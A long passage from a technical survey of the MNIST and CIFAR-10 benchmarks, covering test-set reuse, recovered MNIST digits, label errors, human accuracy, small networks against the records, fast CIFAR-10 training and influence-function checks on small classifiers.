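where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the new photographs are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, then Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) should be the same for every network. It comes to 0.44 for CudaConvNet, 0.41 for the 32-layer residual network, 0.42 for Shake-Shake with Cutout and 0.45 for the PyramidNet. For the other networks it lies between 0.40 and 0.57.

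A single shift in difficulty thus explains most of the results, including why better networks lost fewer points of accuracy but had a larger proportional rise in errors. The smaller losses also count against overfitting, which should have affected the PyramidNet of 2018 more than CudaConvNet, whose designers had far fewer years of test results to draw on.

In the 2019 update, the slope was 1.69, with a 95% interval from 1.63 to 1.76, and the PyramidNet came first on both test sets. The update suggests two reasons why reusing the test set so much did so little harm. Researchers mostly keep a new method only if it beats the previous best, and Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had shown with their Ladder algorithm that a test set can be reused a great many times under this kind of restriction. The networks people train may also be too similar for selection to exploit the quirks of one test set, and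 the convolutional networks did share many of their errors.

Recht and colleagues concede that their results would look the same if reusing the test set had lowered every model's error by about the same amount. Ruling that out requires new test images that nobody had to choose.

### The recovered MNIST digits

MNIST has such images because its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. The other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou recovered them by reconstructing the program that had turned NIST's scans into MNIST images. They ran each version of their program on the scans, matched the results to the 60,000 known training digits, and studied the worst matches to find what was still wrong. In the final version, all but 147 training digits lined up exactly, and those 147 were off by one pixel.

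To check the reconstruction, they tested a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST. Its error was 0.82% on the official test digits, 0.81% on their reconstruction of the same digits, and 1.08% on the 50,000 recovered ones. Other classifiers also made more errors on the recovered digits:

| Classifier | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Fully connected, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
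| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Convolutional network from a public MNIST challenge | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The ranking is almost the same in both columns. Two neighbouring pairs swap places, LeNet-5 with the challenge network and ResNet-18 with VGG-11, but the official scores within each pair differed by only four images. Settings chosen on the official digits also worked well on the recovered ones. The best number of neighbours was the same on both sets. The best fully connected network had 700 hidden units on the official digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but the difference between these sizes was not significant in a paired test.

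This is a cleaner test of reuse than the one on CIFAR-10 because the recovered digits went through the same selection as the official ones, so nobody had to judge again which images were good enough. No one could tune a classifier on them for 25 years. LeNet-5's increase of 0.26 points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it probably isn't due only to chance in which images were drawn.

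Even so, overfitting may not explain all of the rise. The nearest-neighbour classifier has hardly anything to tune, yet its error rose by 0.24 points, nearly as much as LeNet-5's. Students wrote about half of the digits in both sets, so the mix of students and employees can't explain the rise. But only 48 employees wrote the easy half of the official test set, while several times as many must have written the employees' digits among the recovered ones. If those 48 people wrote unusually neatly, the official test set is slightly too easy for every classifier. That would affect all eight rows of the table, so their agreement is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks.

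### Near-duplicates

Some CIFAR-10 test photographs are almost copies of training photographs, so a network can classify them from memory. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) used a network trained on CIFAR-10 to find the training photograph most similar to each test photograph, and a person then judged the closest pairs. Barz and Denzler found 286 test photographs with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set. Most pairs came from the same shot, with a change of colour, scale or position. Recht and colleagues used a looser definition, the same object in the same pose, and counted about 800.

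A 110-layer residual network misclassified 5.3% of the whole test set but none of the test photographs that had duplicates in the training set. Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new photographs from the same web collection, and the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points. The networks' ranking stayed the same except for two that had been one image apart.

Memorised duplicates explain only part of this rise. If the 286 photographs are simply deleted, the 110-layer network makes the same 526 mistakes on 9,714 photographs, which raises its error from 5.26% to 5.41%. With the replacements, its error was 5.77%, or 51 more mistakes than on the original test set. Nearly all of these must be on the roughly 325 new photographs, which gives an error of about 16% on them. On Recht's new test set, a 110-layer residual network had an error of 14.8%. Two teams independently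 picked new photographs from the same source and found them two to three times as hard as CIFAR-10's own. This supports Recht's explanation that the photographs themselves are harder.

Copies of test images in outside training data seem to matter less. Kolesnikov and colleagues deleted fewer than 50,000 photographs from JFT to remove near-duplicates of images in all their test sets. In a separate check, near-duplicates barely changed their results.

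### Luck in training

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 to measure how much its score depends on luck. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, or 140 test photographs.

Jordan then split the test set into two halves to test whether the lucky networks were really better. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Training a network many times and keeping the best copy therefore gives a better score but practically no better network. This also applies to any MNIST or CIFAR-10 record that is the best of many runs.

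Almost all the variation comes from photographs that the network gets right in some runs and wrong in others, independently of each other. One test photograph was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two were independent, a run would get both right 21.97% of the time, and the measured figure was 21.83%. If ε_i is the share of runs that get photograph i wrong, independence implies

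variance of the test error = (1/n²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

For the 10,000 test photographs this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured 0.149.

The formula also gives the expected number of mistakes that two runs share. A standard deviation of 0.145 points is 14.5 images, so Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i) is about 14.5², or 210. The average number of mistakes, Σ ε_i, is 558. Two runs both get photograph i wrong with probability ε_i², so the expected number of shared mistakes is 558 − 210 = 348. Each network therefore makes about 210 mistakes that a network from a second run does not, which is why ensembles help. If a researcher is trying to explain why one network misclassified a photograph, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a network from another run gets it right.

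Jordan's result depends on training the network fully. After only four passes through the training set, accuracy varied by 0.56 points, well above the 0.22 expected under independence, so some of those networks really were better than others. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the experiment using a much faster training method, with 10,000 runs per setting. Even with 20 passes or fewer, the variance in true quality was at most a fifth of the variance in test scores. The result seems to depend on how close training is to convergence, not on how long it runs.

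### Wrong labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. A classifier first flagged images for which it gave another class a much higher probability than the official one. For MNIST, this classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers. Five paid workers then compared each flagged image with clear examples of both classes and chose the official class, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The team counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers confirmed it.

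| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 100 | 275 |
| Official label confirmed | 85 | 221 |
| Majority for the suggested class | 10 | 18 |
| Majority for neither class | 3 | 4 |
| No majority | 2 | 32 |
| Total label errors | 15 | 54 |

The label error rates usually given, 0.15% for MNIST and 0.54% for CIFAR-10, include both wrong labels and unclear images. Most of the disputed MNIST digits clearly belong to another class, while most of the disputed CIFAR-10 photographs are unclear. A majority would replace the label with the suggested one for only 18 of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

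These counts are probably too low, since nobody checked the images that the classifier didn't flag. On ImageNet, experts also checked a sample of unflagged images and found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimated share of label errors from 6% to about 20%. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have far fewer confusing classes, so they should have fewer hidden errors, but no one did the same check on them. According to Northcutt and colleagues, the workers also occasionally all agreed on a correction that was itself wrong.

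Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked overall. On the mislabelled images alone, however, the ranking by corrected labels was nearly the reverse of the ranking by official labels. On CIFAR-10, for example, the smaller VGG-11 did better than VGG-19 on the corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. They found the same pattern in 34 ImageNet models, which is fairly convincing, but the CIFAR-10 result rests on only 18 photographs.

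### How well people do

It is hard to call a label wrong if people can't agree on the right one. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured this disagreement for the whole CIFAR-10 test set. They had 2,571 people each sort 200 photographs into the ten classes, and dropped 14 who failed too many of the obvious examples included as a check. That left 511,400 answers, about 51 per photograph. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the mistakes of several classifiers tended to fall on photographs these people had also disagreed about.

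The best estimate of human error on CIFAR-10 comes from Ho-Phuoc (2018), *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*. Sixty students practised on training photographs and then classified 1,000 test photographs each, with no time limit. Six students saw each test photograph. They were right 93.91% of the time, give or take 1.52 points. Their error of 6.1% is slightly below the 6.61% of the 110-layer residual network from 2015, and about twelve times the record.

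People also misclassify many of the photographs that networks most often get wrong. Recht and colleagues showed nine graduate students the 500 test photographs that the most models had misclassified. The students' accuracy ranged from 67% to 85% and averaged 77%. The best student made 75 mistakes on these 500 photographs, while the Vision Transformer made 50 on all 10,000. The students did about as well (78%) on 115 of the hardest new photographs, so the new photographs do not seem to be harder for people.

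A network trained on 50,000 of CIFAR-10's labels can pick up patterns left by the original image searches, which the students couldn't know. The Vision Transformer's result therefore doesn't show that it sees better than people do, and human error is not a lower limit for a classifier's error on this benchmark.

For MNIST, papers often cite a human error of 0.2%, which would be 20 test digits. Keysers called this an estimate in 2006 and added that no one had measured human error on the whole test set. He cites an AT&T paper, probably *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* by Simard, Le Cun and Denker, which used digits from the Post Office and from NIST. That paper dates from 1993, before MNIST existed. If it is the source, the 0.2% can't be a measurement on MNIST's test set.

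Human error rates on other sets of digits are much higher. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) cites a 1993 paper by Simard and others for a human error above 1.5% on NIST digits, which is hard to reconcile with 0.2% if both numbers come from the same paper. It is consistent with the 1.57% error of the person who sorted NIST's student digits at two a second. The 2022 paper also reports its authors' own error on EMNIST, a newer collection, which was still above 1.5% after a few days of practice, but it describes many EMNIST images as looking more like shapes than digits. None of these numbers is a human error rate for MNIST, and the 0.2% is best treated as an educated guess.

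Some MNIST digits are too ambiguous for anyone to identify from the image. Keysers found that the digits good systems got wrong included 3s that could equally be 5s and 4s that could be 9s. One of the eight digits that all four of his systems missed is labeled 9, but Keysers thought it might be preferable for a classifier to call it a 4.

### An error budget

No one has published a list of the photographs that the Vision Transformer got wrong, so any breakdown of its 50 mistakes is an estimate. The breakdown below assumes that the classifier chose another class whenever most workers preferred that class, which counts as a "mistake", and that it matched the official label half the time when the workers agreed on neither class. The ranges in brackets show the results if it matched all of these labels or as few as possible. For MNIST, the breakdown uses an ensemble with 18 mistakes, the midpoint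 of the 16 to 20 to expect from a 2020 recipe.

| | MNIST, 18 mistakes | CIFAR-10, 50 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10 | 18 |
| Ambiguous images | 2 or 3 (0–5) | 18 (0–32) |
| Real mistakes | 5 or 6 (3–8) | 14 (0–32) |
| Sampling noise in the total (95%) | ±8 | ±14 |

Sampling noise affects the total error count rather than adding a separate group of mistakes. On both benchmarks, it is at least as large as the estimated number of real mistakes. Near the record, a classifier that scores a few images higher could therefore be better, luckier, or more likely to predict the test set's wrong labels.

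The official MNIST record of 9 mistakes doesn't fit the first assumption. A classifier that gave the sensible answer on all 10 clearly mislabelled digits would be scored as making at least 10 mistakes, so An's best ensemble must have matched at least one label that most people reject. Choosing an ensemble by its test score favours such matches. The Vision Transformer may also reproduce some wrong labels, as Northcutt's larger models did, in which case it makes more real mistakes than the table shows. Any wrong labels that the audit missed would lower its number of real mistakes.

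Real mistakes make up a larger share of small networks' errors. The 32-layer residual network, with 460,000 parameters, made 751 mistakes on CIFAR-10. Allowing the same 36 for wrong and ambiguous labels leaves about 715 real ones. The network made 15 times as many mistakes as the Vision Transformer by the official labels, but about 50 times as many if only real mistakes count. On MNIST, the slimmed SimpleNet made 28 mistakes, about 15 of them real, so its ratio to the 18-mistake ensemble rises from 1.6 to nearly 3. Both corrected ratios are very uncertain because their denominators are so small. But the official labels clearly make small networks look closer to the record than they are, because bad labels add about the same number of mistakes to both networks in each comparison.

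## Small networks against settled records, 2021 to 2026

The records on both benchmarks have hardly moved since 2020. On MNIST, the nine-network ensemble of An and colleagues still has the lowest published error, with 9 misclassified digits. On CIFAR-10, the lowest error has fallen from 50 misclassified photographs to about 40. A convolutional network with a few hundred thousand parameters makes about 20 more mistakes than the record-holder on MNIST and at least 400 more on CIFAR-10. Better training accounts for a large part of the CIFAR-10 gap, but nobody has closed the rest without larger networks or outside data.

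### The records in late 2026

Ten of the MNIST results in the Papers With Code 2 archive date from 2021 or later, and none has even as few as the 13 mistakes of Byerly's ensembles. The best, a capsule network from January 2021, has an error of 0.16%. The newest, from October 2024, is a single network designed to be easy to explain, with an error of 0.20%.

Pretraining on photographs brought the last large drop in error on CIFAR-10, but it has not helped on MNIST. SEER, a 10-billion-parameter network trained on uncurated images, has an MNIST error of 0.58% in the same archive. *Task Matrices* (2025) tested a vision transformer from DINOv3, a family of networks that Meta trained on unlabelled images. The transformer misclassified about 50 test digits after fine-tuning on MNIST, and about 130 when the network was left unchanged and only a new linear classifier was trained on top. The slimmed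 SimpleNet of 2016, with 300,000 parameters and no outside data, made 28 mistakes. Pretraining on photographs apparently adds little to what a network can learn from MNIST's 60,000 training digits, although *Task Matrices* was comparing ways to reuse networks, which did not require a record MNIST result.

On CIFAR-10, *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy for the family's largest network, which has 7 billion parameters. The team kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Because of rounding, 99.6% could mean 35 to 45 mistakes. Seven other large pretrained networks in the same comparison score 99.3% to 99.5%, including one with 18 billion parameters, so size makes little difference at this level. There may be little left to gain, since Northcutt's checkers could not confirm the labels of 54 test photographs.

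Bruno, Moroni and Martinelli (2022), in *Efficient Adaptive Ensembling for Image Classification*, report an error of 0.388% on CIFAR-10 with only about 11 million parameters. They trained two copies of EfficientNet-b0, a compact convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on different halves of the training set until each fitted its half almost perfectly. They then froze both copies and trained a final layer on their combined features.

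Their own comparisons make this result hard to believe. When they trained the networks in the usual way, the best one had an error of 2.63%, and joining such networks with the same kind of last layer lowered it only to 2.51%. Giving each network half as many images should make it worse, yet the pair trained this way made less than a sixth as many mistakes. Five networks, each with a smaller share of the images, had an error of 3.36%. Since DINOv3's figure and Bruno's both round to 0.4%, the record is about 40 mistakes whether or not the smaller network's result is correct.

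For networks that learn from CIFAR-10 images alone, the lowest error rate without an obvious problem is 0.99%, from *Sample-Efficient Neural Architecture Search by Learning Action Space* (2019). The network, LaNet-L, has 44.1 million parameters, and a search program found it after trying 800 designs. With lighter augmentation its error was 1.53%, so the stronger augmentation, which included AutoAugment, prevented 54 mistakes.

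*Astroformer* (Dagli, 2023) reports 0.88% for a mixture of convolutional and attention layers, also without extra training data. But the paper's table also marks the 2020 Vision Transformer as using no extra data, although Google had pretrained it on 303 million photographs, and Papers With Code 2 lists Astroformer as using extra data. The safer figure of 0.99% amounts to only 11 more misclassified photographs.

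### What became of the leaderboards

For years, researchers looked up records like these on Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their code and ranked their results. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down around 24 July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), the leaderboards are gone and the old address now leads to a list of popular papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

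The replacements are patchy. The archived MNIST list leaves out An's 0.09%. The archived CIFAR-10 list has only 15 entries, eight of them versions of one compact network for phones and similar devices, with accuracies from 84.6% to 87.7%. Codesota presents itself as the successor to Papers with Code, but the top entry on its *CIFAR-10* page is still the Vision Transformer at 99.5%. The site dates this result 2026, apparently because it imported the entry that April. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face announced another revival in June 2026, in which AI agents read papers and fill in the leaderboards while Rogge checks the results. For now, anyone who wants the record on either benchmark has to read the papers.

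### What researchers use the datasets for now

The main attraction of both datasets is that a researcher can test an idea in minutes on one graphics processor. In *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026), AI agents propose and program new network designs, and each CIFAR-10 experiment may take at most 30 minutes. If the code fails, the agents get up to ten more attempts.

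*WisdomNet* (2026) adds one unit to a trained network so that it can decline to answer when it is unsure. The test uses only the 4s and 9s in MNIST, which people also confuse. A small convolutional network misclassified 11 of the 1,991 test digits. With the added unit, it made no mistakes but rejected 4.2% of the digits, or about 84. A user would have to check almost eight digits by hand for every mistake avoided.

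Many published networks fall far short of the record. *Empirical Ablation and Ensemble Optimization of a Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) compares design choices on CIFAR-10, and its best ensemble reaches 89.23% accuracy, with 1,077 mistakes. That score was unremarkable by 2013, so a paper's date is a poor guide to its networks' accuracy.

### The gap at different sizes

The table compares networks of different sizes with records of 9 mistakes on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. Several rows show older networks because their sizes are known and their errors are low. Modern training would probably improve the two LeNets. Two CIFAR-10 rows are estimates from Rosenfeld's error formula, for networks trained with ordinary augmentation.

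| Network | Parameters | Test error | Images wrong | More than the record | Error ratio | Share of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | | |
| LeNet-1, 1995 | about 3,000 | 1.7% | 170 | 161 | 19 | 98.2% |
| LeNet-4, 1995 | about 17,000 | 1.1% | 110 | 101 | 12 | 98.9% |
| Simard's network, 2003 | 132,540 | 0.40% | 40 | 31 | 4.4 | 99.7% |
| Slimmed SimpleNet, 2016 | 300,000 | 0.28% | 28 | 19 | 3.1 | 99.8% |
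| An's network with 3×3 filters, 2020 | 1.1 million | 0.31% | 31 | 22 | 3.4 | 99.8% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| Estimate from the formula | 10,000 | 26% | about 2,600 | about 2,600 | 66 | 71% |
| Pruned 20-layer residual network, 2018 | 32,000 | about 9.5% | 950 | 910 | 24 | 90% |
| Estimate from the formula | 100,000 | 11% | about 1,100 | about 1,100 | 28 | 88% |
| DenseCNN | 300,634 | 8.5% | 850 | 810 | 21 | 91.0% |
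| 32-layer residual network with AutoAugment, 2018 | about 460,000 | 4.5% | 450 | 410 | 11 | 95.4% |
| Small DenseNet, 2016 | 0.8 million | 4.51% | 451 | 411 | 11 | 95.4% |
| Jordan's speed-training network, 2024 | 1.97 million | 5.99% | 599 | 559 | 15 | 93.8% |
| Network found by L2NAS, 2021 | 3.8 million | 2.49% | 249 | 209 | 6.2 | 97.7% |

On MNIST, a network with about 130,000 parameters can come within a few dozen errors of the record, and the larger networks in the table do little better. Even very simple networks do well. In *Low-Energy Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) using Hadamard Method* (2022), a network with one convolutional layer of 7×7 filters made 117 errors, and one with three such layers made 62.

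Networks of similar size make many more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. At about 300,000 parameters, the slimmed SimpleNet makes 28 mistakes on MNIST, while DenseCNN makes 850 on CIFAR-10. The smallest network that Rosenfeld's team trained has 2,700 parameters, close to the size of LeNet-1, and the formula gives it an error of about 44% on CIFAR-10. A network with 1,000 parameters would lie outside the range of the fit, so the formula's estimate for it would be unreliable.

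The formula gives an error of about 17% for an ordinary network of 32,000 parameters, but the pruned network of that size had an error of at most 9.5%. The 9.5% in the table is the error of the full network, which Frankle and Carbin had to train before pruning.

The choice of record changes the error ratios far more than it changes the gaps in misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, using LaNet-L, which made 99 mistakes without outside data, as the record lowers the 32-layer residual network's ratio from 11 to 4.5 and its gap from 410 images to 351. On MNIST, using the average of An's ensembles with randomly chosen members lowers SimpleNet's ratio from 3.1 to 1.5 and its gap from 19 images to nine.

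### Training to 94% in seconds

While the records stayed the same, some researchers competed to reach a fixed accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible. The usual target, set by Stanford's DAWNBench contest in 2017, is 94%, which is close to human accuracy. Keller Jordan's *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* describes the rules. Timing starts when the program first reads the training images and ends when it has classified the test images, and accuracy must average at least 94% over many runs. Jordan measured all times on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, on which the previous best program took 6.3 seconds.

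The network is a plain stack of seven convolutional layers with 1.97 million parameters, twice the limit for a small network here. Its first layer has 2×2 filters, and the others have 3×3 filters. Jordan started from an ordinary training program and added one change at a time, each time measuring how long the network took to reach 94%:

| Change | Passes through the training set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
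| Ordinary training | 45 | 18.3 |
| First layer computed from image statistics | 21 | 8.0 |
| Later layers start by copying their input | 18 | 6.8 |
| Faster learning for some of the biases | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Lookahead | 12 | 4.6 |
| Six views of each test image instead of two | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Alternating mirror images | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Compiled code | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The first change saved the most time. A 2×2 patch of a colour photograph consists of 12 numbers, which are strongly correlated because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Before training, the program calculates 12 filters that turn these into 12 uncorrelated numbers with equal variance. It also includes the negative of each filter, because the nonlinear function that follows suppresses negative values and would otherwise lose information. The filter weights stay fixed during training, so the network doesn't have to learn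 them.

In the later layers, the first filters initially pass their input through unchanged, and the rest start with random weights. The network can therefore use information from the image right away. Lookahead keeps a second, slower-changing copy of the weights and regularly pulls the faster-changing weights back to it, which makes training steadier.

The alternating mirror images were Jordan's idea. Programs usually mirror each training photograph at random half the time, so about half of the photographs appear the same way round in two successive passes. Jordan's program chooses at random only in the first pass and then alternates. Any two successive passes therefore include both versions of every photograph, or 100,000 different images instead of about 75,000.

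The scores also depend on averaging the network's outputs over six views of each test photograph, made by shifting it by a pixel and mirroring it. With only the original view, accuracy falls from 94.0% to about 93.2%, or roughly 75 more mistakes. A researcher who analyzes how this network works is studying the less accurate version.

Training the same network for longer brings diminishing returns. With six views, it made 598 mistakes after 10 passes, 518 after 40 and 513 after 80. Cutout, which hides part of each training image, raised the number to 719 after 10 passes but lowered it to 476 after 80. The recipe that reaches 94% fastest therefore doesn't give the lowest error.

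For higher targets, Jordan also enlarged the network. The program that reaches 96% takes 46.3 seconds, and its layer sizes imply about 12.7 million parameters. It does 20 times as much arithmetic as the 94% program and makes about a third fewer mistakes. Across the 94%, 95% and 96% targets, error is roughly proportional to the amount of arithmetic raised to the power −0.14. At that rate, halving the mistakes takes roughly 150 times as much arithmetic.

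Even so, training recipes have improved a lot. Jordan points out that the best CIFAR-10 accuracy in 2011 was 80.5%, from a method that used 26 times as much arithmetic as the 94% program. The 96% program also works well on CIFAR-100. With its CIFAR-10 settings, it beat the best published results for a standard ResNet-18 by 1.7 percentage points, although averaging over several views of each image gave it some advantage.

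### Comparing optimizers, and programs improved by AI

Fast training makes small improvements easier to measure. If a change raises average accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, or two of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a researcher needs about 133 runs to detect it reliably, because accuracy varies by about 0.14 points between runs. Jordan calculates that this takes 11.1 hours with a standard five-minute training program and 7.3 minutes with the program that reaches 94% accuracy.

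This makes the contest a useful test for optimizers, the rules that turn each batch of training images into changes to the weights. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new optimizer of the same name cut the record time for 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds. Muon treats each layer's update as a matrix and adjusts it so that a few directions don't dominate. It later proved useful at a very different scale, when the Chinese company behind the Kimi language models adopted it to train them. The contest's page, *cifar10 airbench*, gives times of 2.59 seconds for 94% and 27.3 seconds for 96%, which takes a standard ResNet-18 seven minutes.

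By 2026, Muon had become the optimizer that others tried to beat. Wizwand's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10 AIRBench (val)* lists a March comparison between Muon and another optimizer, MUD. After eight training passes, Muon reached 94.02% in 2.97 seconds, while MUD reached 93.34% in almost the same time. On this network, MUD needed 13 passes and 4.75 seconds to match Muon's accuracy, reaching 94.07% in about 60% more time. The site labels these as inference times, but they grow with the number of training passes, so they are presumably training times.

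AI systems have also improved the training programs. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, gave the 96% program to five AI agents, which specialised in architecture, optimization, augmentation, the loss function and regularisation. The agents proposed changes, wrote the code and submitted it for testing, and each could see which earlier attempts had failed and why. A separate program measured the time, so an agent could not gain by reporting a false one, and rejected any version whose average accuracy was below 96%. Nobody chose or repaired the agents' proposals during the search.

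Over 97 trials, the agents cut the time from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds, or 4.6%, through four successive improvements. Their proposals included networks with fewer but wider layers. Ning and colleagues say the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the original transformer. The gain is modest, but the starting program was already the product of years of competition. The gain is also only in speed, since the agents had no reason to lower the error once accuracy passed 96%.

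### What closes the gap

On MNIST, training recipes and a modest number of parameters close nearly all of the gap to the record. The slimmed SimpleNet misclassifies about nine more images than an ensemble with randomly chosen members, and combining several networks would probably reduce that difference.

On CIFAR-10, a better training recipe closes much of the gap to the record. AutoAugment alone closed 44% of the 730-mistake gap between the 32-layer residual network and the present record. With a poor recipe, a large network can do little better than a small one. In *CIFAR-10 CUDA models*, a set of single training runs, a ResNet-50 with 23.5 million parameters made only 30 fewer mistakes than the 300,634-parameter DenseCNN. It made nearly twice as many mistakes as the much smaller residual network trained with AutoAugment.

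Better designs help too, but the best results still come from larger networks. *L2NAS* (2021) used a search program to find a network with 3.8 million parameters that averaged 249 mistakes. *Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search by Learning Search Space Partitions* (2024) searched for networks that are both accurate and small, and found one with 1.62 million parameters that did about as well as networks with at least 2.8 million from earlier searches.

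In these results, the 32-layer network trained with AutoAugment makes 410 more mistakes than the record network. Switching to the 3.8-million-parameter network removes about 200 of them, and switching from that to LaNet-L, which has 44.1 million parameters, removes about 150 more. Removing the last 60 or so has required outside data and, apart from Bruno's doubtful result, networks with hundreds of millions of parameters or more. The first two steps also include better designs and training, so they overstate the effect of size alone.

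Pretraining on outside data doesn't guarantee a compact network a lower error rate. Bruno and colleagues' best ordinarily trained EfficientNet-b0, with about 5 million parameters and ImageNet pretraining, made 263 mistakes, slightly more than the smaller L2NAS network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of pretraining, because Bruno and colleagues used no augmentation.

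Distillation might let a small network benefit indirectly from outside data. It trains the small network to reproduce a large network's output probabilities instead of just the official labels. For a blurry cat, the large network might give a probability of 70% for cat and 25% for dog, which gives more information than the label "cat" does. None of the small networks in the table was trained this way, so their error rates don't show how much distillation could lower the error of a network of the same size.

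## Explanation methods tested on small classifiers, 2017 to 2022

Small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks became common test material for explanation methods because a researcher can check an explanation against what happens. If a method attributes a mistake to one training image, the researcher can delete that image and retrain the network in minutes. Doing this a hundred times is practical for a small network but not for one that takes weeks to train. A method that works on a small network may fail on a larger one, as happened with influence functions, which estimate the effect of single training images. But a test of saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter to a network's output, gave much the same results on MNIST networks as on a large ImageNet network.

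### Influence functions

Suppose a network mistakes a 7 for a 1, and a researcher wants to know which training images are responsible. The direct way is to remove one training image, retrain, and measure how the network's loss on that 7 changes. (The loss is the number that training tries to lower. It is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.) Doing this for every MNIST training image would take 60,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical technique that estimates all these changes from a single trained network:

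change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here n is the number of training images, and g_z and g_test are the gradients for the removed training image z and for the test image. A gradient lists how fast the loss on an image changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. The formula follows in three steps:

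1. At the end of training, the gradients of all the training images add up to zero, so no small change in the weights lowers the average loss.
2. Removing image z upsets this balance by g_z / n. The weights move to a new minimum, a shift of about H⁻¹g_z / n. They move further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply.
3. Multiplying this shift by g_test gives the change in the test loss.

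A positive result means that the training image was helpful, since the loss rises without it.

The Hessian, H, takes a lot of computation, but including it substantially changes the results. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell 1s from 7s. Leaving out H makes every training 7 appear helpful for recognising a test 7, because pixel values are never negative and any two images therefore overlap. Many training 7s turn out to be harmful when H is included. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 6.8 million for a network with 2,616 parameters and 650 trillion for one with 25.5 million. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by approximating H⁻¹g_test directly, which they needed to do only once per test image.

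The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum and that the loss is bowl-shaped, with only one minimum. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, can meet both conditions. Koh and Liang trained one with 7,840 weights on MNIST and picked a test digit it misclassified. They then removed the 500 training digits with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and retrained the model after each removal. The estimated changes in the test digit's loss closely matched the actual changes.

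Neural networks violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang's convolutional network had 2,616 parameters, fewer than LeNet-1, and they trained it on a tenth of MNIST because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its loss curved downwards in some directions. To correct for this, they added a small constant to the diagonal of H, a step called damping. They then removed each of the 100 most influential digits in turn, each time continuing training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86.

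### The same check on larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the check on networks with up to 50 layers. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For each test image, they retrained the network without each of the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, one at a time. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and actual changes, which is 1 if the two orderings of the training images match and 0 if they are unrelated. They trained all these networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

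| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet, 44,000 parameters | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG, 13 layers | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG, 14 layers | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Residual, 18 layers | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
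| Residual, 50 layers | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

On MNIST, most of the decline comes between the smallest network, with 2,600 parameters, and LeNet, with 44,000. LeNet is still small, so the estimates became unreliable long before networks reached the size of the record-holders. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images, so a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. The results clearly separate the smallest network from LeNet, but they don't reliably separate LeNet from the 50-layer network.

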